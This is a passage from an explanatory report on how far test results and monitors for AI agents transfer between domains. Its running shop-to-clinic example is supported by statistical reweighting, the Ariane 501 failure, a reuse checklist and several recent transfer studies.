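The third phase could expose some of these differences, since it compares how the systems behave. But engineers can run only the safe scenarios on the real vehicle, because they use a proxy to avoid running the dangerous ones. The vacuum and the car may both steer around a cardboard box at walking pace and still behave differently when a child runs into the road. Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy is unlikely to cover everything, call their scales arbitrary, and say that the method depends on measuring similarity. They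 report no test results showing whether their scores measure it.

Under this scheme, the shop's agent would look like an excellent proxy for the clinic's. Both run on the same model and harness, neither moves, and both provide a service by looking up records. They would differ mainly in their scores for human risk, which describe how bad a failure would be. But the clinic also needs to know whether its agent would fail for reasons that never arise in the shop.

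### Reweighting old results

A more exact way to reuse results is to divide the requests into types. If the agent handles each type equally well in both domains, the clinic can predict its overall success from the shop's results and its own mix of requests:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \sum_z s_{\text{old}}(z)\, w_{\text{new}}(z)$$

Here $z$ is a type of request, $s_{\text{old}}(z)$ is the agent's success rate on that type in the old domain, and $w_{\text{new}}(z)$ is the type's share of requests in the new one. The figures in this example are invented:

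| Type of request | Success in the shop | Share in the shop | Share at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record, plain request | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| Incomplete record | 80% | 8% | 30% |
| Pressure to break a rule | 60% | 2% | 20% |

In the shop, the agent succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.08 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.6 = 95.8\%$ of cases. With the clinic's shares, the success rate is $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 85\%$. The failure rate more than triples, from 4.2% to 15%, although the agent is no worse at any type of request.

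The prediction is also less certain than the old result. If the shop's figures come from 1,000 independent requests, only 20 involved pressure to break a rule. That small sample added little to the shop's margin of error because such requests were 2% of the total, but at the clinic they are 20%. The 95% margin of error grows from about 1.2 percentage points to about 5, even if the clinic knows exactly the share of each request type it receives.

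The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent's success rate within each type stays the same. An incomplete record in the shop might lack a delivery date, which the agent can get from the courier. An incomplete record at the clinic might lack a drug that the patient bought abroad, which no database contains. If the agent's success rate on incomplete records therefore fell from 80% to 50%, its overall success rate would be 76% instead of 85%.

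The other assumption is that the old tests included every type of request that occurs in the new domain. Requests involving drug interactions do not meet this assumption. A customer can return a kettle and a toaster together without either affecting the other, but two drugs that are each safe alone can be dangerous in combination. The shop's tests included no such cases, so reweighting their results cannot give a success rate for them.

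The clinic can still calculate limits on the agent's overall success rate. If 10% of its renewals involve an interaction and the agent succeeds on 85% of the rest, the overall rate lies between 76.5% and 86.5%. This fairly narrow range includes the possibility that the agent fails on every renewal with an interaction, which could mean 30 harmful orders a month if the clinic handles 300 renewals.

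### When reweighting is justified

Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out what has to be true for it to give the right answer. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average, without running another trial:

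$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

In this formula, $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is the age group, and $do(x)$ means that the researchers assign treatment $x$ instead of letting people choose it. An asterisk marks quantities for New York. The formula is the clinic's rule with age groups in place of types of request, and it holds if each age group responds to the treatment the same way in both cities.

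Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They add a square pointing to each variable in which the two populations may differ. In the first example, the only square points to age. A square pointing to the outcome would mean that people of the same age might respond differently, so the formula would no longer be justified. Researchers can't work out where the squares belong from statistics alone, because they also have to know how the differences between the populations arise. If they have to put a square on every variable, they can't infer anything about New York from the trial.

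In the second example, the researchers recorded people's language skills but not their age, and only age affects how people respond. New Yorkers with a given skill level may be much older than people in Los Angeles with the same level, so the effect at that level can differ between the cities.

The clinic would make this mistake if it sorted requests by message length. Suppose the agent succeeds on 98% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. In the shop, half of the long messages are hard, because customers write at length about complicated disputes, so the agent succeeds on 79% of long messages. At the clinic, many patients write long messages to be polite, and only a fifth of the long messages are hard, so the agent succeeds on 90.4% of them. Length itself has no effect on the agent in this example, but a long message is more likely to be hard in the shop than at the clinic.

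The third example concerns a variable that the treatment changes, such as a blood marker, so the researchers need to know how common each value will be in New York under treatment. At the clinic, the share of patients who mention a symptom depends on whether anyone asks. If the clinic takes that share from conversations with physicians, but its agent asks less often than they do, the weights will be wrong. The clinic should use types that are settled before the agent acts, such as the number of drugs on the patient's record.

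A diagram of the move from the shop to the clinic would have one square pointing to the mix of requests and another pointing directly to the outcome, because the clinic also has different rules, tools and standards for an acceptable run. Reweighting corrects only for the mix, so the predicted 85% isn't a sound estimate for the clinic. Reweighting is better suited to moving from one clinic to another with the same drug list, software and procedures but older patients. Even then, someone would have to argue that the agent handles each type of request equally well in both clinics.

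### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The developers had taken the unit's design, and especially its software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

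One function of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so staff could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. Staff used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it so the two rockets would have the same software.

The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and steered the rocket sharply to correct an error that didn't exist.

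Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of failure and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal variable that caused the failure, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, the horizontal variable did stay safely within its limit.

The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. The unit's other tests were rigorous and exceeded what engineers expected for Ariane 5. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real unit, partly because the engineers considered the unit fully qualified. The Board saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. It found that a ground test with simulated signals would have revealed the fault. ESA's *Ariane 501*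 (1996) announced that engineers would run real trajectories on the unit's electronics and improve the flow of information between the teams responsible for the equipment and those responsible for the whole rocket.

Ariane 4's record contained no flights with such high horizontal velocity, so there was no success rate for them to use in the reweighting rule. The two rockets came from the same programme and were far more alike than a shop and a clinic. The failure also makes Kosmidis's comparison of software standards less reassuring, because software that complies with both standards may still receive inputs outside its tested range. Space engineers still reuse software, and CEN's *Space product assurance* (2021) gives guidance on how to do it.

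### Checks before reuse

The clinic can apply the following checks to any result from the shop. If a result fails a check, the clinic needs new evidence on that point.

1. Name the claim, the component and its exact version. "The agent is reliable" is too vague to reuse, while "the login component rejects expired passwords" may be specific enough.
2. Compare the intended function in both domains, and remove any feature that the new domain doesn't need. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that no software function should run during flight unless the flight needs it.
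3. Write down the old operating conditions as ranges, including the ones that everyone took for granted, and compare them with the new ones. If no shop customer ever had more than ten items on record, the tests reveal little about a patient with 25 prescriptions.
4. Map every requirement of the new domain to the old evidence as a full, partial or missing match. Check that words such as "duplicate" and "hazard" mean the same in both.
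5. Sort cases into types that don't depend on the agent's behaviour, and explain why success within each type should be the same in both domains.
6. Count the old tests of each type. Treat a type with no tests as a possible failure in every case, and remember that a type with 20 tests supports only a rough estimate.
7. Reweight the results with the new shares, include the margin of error, and compare them with the new domain's limits. Do this separately for severe failures.
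8. Test a sample in the new domain against the prediction. If the agent should succeed on 80% of incomplete records but manages only 33 of 50, chance alone would produce a result that low about 1.4% of the time, so the clinic should stop relying on the old rate.
9. Test the component inside the complete new system with realistic inputs, and don't count an identical copy as an independent backup. A second copy of the same model may overlook the same drug interaction.
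10. Have someone from outside the original project review the reasons for reuse, and record which changes would cancel the decision.

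## Measurements of transfer between domains

Several research teams have measured what carries over from one domain to another. Some applied a validation tool to a new domain, some compared models' scores across domains, and some trained an agent in one domain and tested it in others.

### A classifier that predicts success

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a classifier called Precog-RM to predict from a trajectory whether the run succeeds. A text encoder first turns each action, and each response from the environment, into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network then condenses the whole run into a list of 128 numbers, $z$. For each task, the software averages these lists over a few runs labelled as successes, which gives $c_{\text{pass}}$, and over a few labelled as failures, which gives $c_{\text{fail}}$.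 It scores a new run by its distance from the two averages:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - c_{\text{pass}}\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert z - c_{\text{pass}}\rVert} + e^{-\lVert z - c_{\text{fail}}\rVert}}$$

A run at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures gets a probability of 73%.

The study used three benchmarks. τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, covers customer service, and BFCLv3 tests whether an agent calls the right functions over several turns. In AgentClinic, an agent plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The study ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini 50 times each on every selected task and held back a third of the tasks for testing.

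They measured the classifier by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

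| Training data | Customer service | Function calling | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| Function calling | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| Customer service and function calling | 0.919 | 0.872 | 0.623 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random network) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

The random network scores well above chance because it also compares each new run with labelled runs of the same task. Training on the wrong domain made the classifier worse than the random network. On medical diagnosis, classifiers trained only on the other benchmarks scored about 0.62, compared with 0.678 for the random network. The same happened on the other two benchmarks whenever the training data left them out, and adding a second unrelated benchmark didn't reliably fix the problem.

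The classifier's performance dropped less on a new model than on a new domain. When Gill and colleagues trained it on one model's runs and tested it on another's, within the same benchmark, the average AUROC was 0.795. Training on runs from two models raised the average to 0.835, close to the score of about 0.86 for models that were in the training data.

The medical result comes from only 13 or 14 test tasks per model. AgentClinic is also a difficult benchmark for any such classifier, because an agent can often guess the diagnosis from its medical knowledge, whatever it asked the patient. To test for this, each model made its final diagnosis ten times from the same conversation. For the three models, the ten diagnoses were all right or all wrong in only 40% to 61% of runs. This variation limits any classifier's AUROC to between 0.89 and 0.95, but it can't explain a score of 0.62, since a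 classifier trained on medical runs reached 0.79. For the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, the ten diagnoses agreed in 95% of runs, so outcomes may be easier to predict for current models.

### What this means for monitors and judges

Suppose 15 of the clinic's 300 monthly renewals fail, and the clinic wants a monitor that flags 12 of those failures. If the monitor's scores for good and failed renewals follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.908 would also flag about 43 good renewals a month. At 0.789, it would flag about 110. At 0.62, it would flag about 188, or two-thirds of the good ones, and the physicians would soon stop reading the alerts.

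The clinic can't avoid this by labelling a few of its own runs, because the 0.62 comes from the main tests, which already gave the classifier four successes and four failures from each new task. But the clinic could share a classifier with the shop if both contributed labelled training runs. The version trained on all three benchmarks did almost as well on each as the version trained on that benchmark alone.

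Even a classifier trained on renewals would have two limitations. Gill and colleagues excluded tasks that a model always passed or always failed, and required at least five failures in 50 runs for the test tasks. The clinic worries most about failures that are far rarer than that. The classifier also ignores the order of steps, because adding information about order lowered its accuracy. An agent that consults the interaction database after ordering a drug could therefore get the same score as one that consults it first, a difference that a written rule over the trajectory would catch.

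Predicting failure before a run ends is harder still. The researchers tested a version of the classifier built for unfinished runs, stopping each run once the classifier was at least 90% confident in its prediction. This ended 45% of customer-service runs early, and 84% of those predictions were correct. On the medical benchmark, the accuracy of early predictions was close to chance, even though this version had been trained on medical runs.

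The study didn't test language models as judges. A judge that reads written criteria doesn't depend on one set of training runs as the classifier does, so it may transfer better to a new domain. But that is worth measuring, because the classifier scored low on medicine despite scoring high on customer service.

### Correlations between scores

Scores might transfer between domains better than tools do. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 language models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions from 56 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. The correlation between the models' scores in each pair of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916, so a model that did well in one subject usually did well in others.

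They then estimated each model's ability $\theta$ in each subject, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\theta + d)}}$$

Here $d$ is how easy the question is, and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The models' ranking by estimated overall ability had a rank correlation above 0.98 with their ranking in most subjects in fields such as history, biology and law. The correlation was 0.697 for global facts and only 0.442 for college mathematics.

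The highest of these figures are high partly because the method pulls the estimates for each subject towards the overall ability. College mathematics differs despite that pull. When Xie and colleagues forced all subjects to share one ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places.

The sample is less varied than its size suggests. About 98% of the models are community-made variants of a fairly small set of originals, and half of the models with a recorded size have around 7 billion parameters. The models are also old, and they answered exam questions without using tools. The study is therefore good evidence that such models tend to know other subjects well if they know one well, but weak evidence about agents.

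Agents' scores in two domains can also be highly correlated even when performance is much lower in one of them. If every agent scored 40 percentage points lower at the clinic than in the shop, the correlation would be perfect, but an agent that scored 95% in the shop would score 55% at the clinic. The clinic could use the shop's scores to decide which agents to try first, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough.

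Correlations are less useful for choosing between similar models. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared general benchmarks with SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 percentage points on the coding tasks. A sample that includes very weak and very strong models will show a high correlation on almost any pair of tests, but a buyer usually chooses among models that are all fairly strong.

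Qin and colleagues then built a test by turning steps from successful recorded trajectories into questions, such as which plan should come next, for software engineering and web research. Scores on both sets of questions correlated strongly with results on SWE-bench Verified, so the web-research questions also helped predict coding performance.

Across all 14 models, the paper's average scores for software and web research have a correlation of about 0.92, which falls to about 0.77 without the three weakest models. Kimi K2 ranked first on the software questions but fifth on the research questions, so a research team that chose the best software model would have missed four better ones. The scores are for questions about agents' work, not complete runs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI also later found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

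In 2025, METR compared AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete half the time, across domains. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly one to several hours on benchmarks of software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons were about 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon for programming would have a horizon of one to three minutes for screen work. Horizons in both areas were growing at similar rates, while Tesla's driving software improved more slowly.

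Growth rates therefore seemed to carry over between some domains much better than horizons did. METR had to estimate how long people need for many of the tasks, so the ratios are rough. Its later estimates, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol, come from a suite of mostly software tasks and don't update the comparison. The clinic can't use them to infer how long a case its agent can handle.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

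A training experiment can show how improving a model at one task affects its other skills, whereas correlations compare different models at one point in time. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for success. They used four simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), a puzzle about pushing boxes (Sokoban) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). They trained the model in one environment and tested it in the other three.

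The model could barely do the laboratory tasks at first, so the researchers gave it some preparatory training on examples from all the environments except the puzzle. The table gives its success rates after that preparation and after further training in each environment:

| Further training | Household | Shopping | Puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
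| Household | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shopping | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Puzzle | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training an agent in one environment raised its success rate there and lowered it in every other one. The size of one drop is unclear because the paper gives the success rate for shopping after household training as 30.5% in one table and 17.8% in another.

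Training on household tasks reduced the model's performance on laboratory tasks more than training on the puzzle did, even though household and laboratory tasks both involve handling objects in rooms. This is a problem for predicting transfer from a list of shared features, as in the comparison between a robot vacuum and a car.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves an agent's skills in other environments better if the training environment gives it more information to process and requires longer plans. They call this evidence indicative. It comes from only four environments, and many other differences between them could explain the pattern. They therefore tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions. By their formula, total success in the other environments was 6% to 33% higher than after training without the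 details. This is better evidence than the original pattern, because the tasks stayed the same. But in the experiments with the prepared model, eight of the nine success rates in other environments were still lower than before reinforcement learning.

The preparatory training had mixed effects too. Puzzle training reduced the model's success at shopping by 56% without the preparation and by 11% with it. The preparation had included shopping examples but no puzzles. When trained on other tasks, the prepared model lost about a third of its success on the puzzle, while the unprepared model lost none.

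The model dates from 2024 and is very small by current standards, so the size of these losses may not apply to newer models. Their direction is still a useful warning for the clinic, because further training on shop conversations may make the provider's model better at refunds and worse at renewals.

### Research agents in new fields

Larger agents can also lose much of their measured performance in a neighbouring field. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, gave agents a research question from a published paper and withheld the paper's method and conclusion. The agents had to design experiments, run them and report what they found. A language model then split each report into separate claims and compared them with the paper's findings. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's claims that match the paper (precision) and the share of the paper's findings that the agent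 recovered (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent with 40% precision and 60% recall would score 48 out of 100.

The main set has 30 tasks on the behaviour of language models. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9 on it, OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 37.9, and OpenHands with the older o4-mini scored 31.9. All three agents averaged below 25 on ten tasks from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks.

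The harness affected how much a better model helped. On the main set, replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 in OpenHands raised the score by about six points. On the five neural-network tasks, GPT-5 was not consistently better than o4-mini in the same harness, and it exceeded a 60-minute limit on three of them. Codex, running a version of GPT-5 in its own harness, finished the same tasks in time. A validator who tested only the main set would have expected GPT-5 to keep its lead in OpenHands.

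The cause of most errors also changed. On the main set, agents mostly chose poor experiments or drew unsupported conclusions, while on the neural-network tasks, which need more computing, they more often failed to write or run the experiment properly. A monitor designed to catch the first kind of error could miss the second.

Some of the drop may come from the test conditions. The main set had no strict time limit, and agents did better on vision tasks where they could generate their own images than on those where they had to set up an outside dataset. The results also varied greatly between runs, and there were only ten tasks. All the new fields are part of machine learning, so the study covers a much smaller change than the move from a shop to a clinic. Wang and colleagues ran most of the experiments in August 2025. Current agents would probably score higher on both sets, but the gap between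 the sets might remain.

The test method needed little change for the new fields. The researchers could select papers, withhold the papers' conclusions and compare claims in the same way, but they needed new datasets and reference findings for each task.

### What testers could share in practice

Two exercises from 2025 give some idea of what testers can share outside a research laboratory. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The deployers came from several industries, including health care and finance.

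The testers could use many of the same techniques across these industries. They attacked systems with hostile inputs, inspected intermediate steps as well as final answers, and used language models as judges. But each tester and deployer had to work out which risks mattered in their application and what counted as an acceptable answer. Suitable test data were rarely available, so testers often had to create them with help from the deployer's experts. They also needed people to check the language models' judgments.

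The pilot covered more industries than any of the experiments above, and its applications were in real use. It is a weaker measurement of transfer because each pair tested a different system in its own way, and nobody reused a finished test in another industry to count how many faults it still found. Many of the applications answered questions or summarised documents, so they had less freedom to act than the clinic's agent.

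The international network of national AI institutes ran a more uniform exercise on agents in the same year. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes could share scenarios, simulated tools and scoring instructions, but for tests in other languages they had to translate the material and have people who knew the language check the judges' decisions.

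Because the institutes started from common tasks, they could compare results more directly than the pilot's participants could. But they mainly varied language and test settings, and studied only a few kinds of risk. The exercise supports two countries sharing a scenario about leaked data. It gives the clinic much less reason to assume that a fraud scenario from the shop will help detect a patient who hides an addiction, since a physician would first have to specify what that patient asks for and which answers should make the agent stop.
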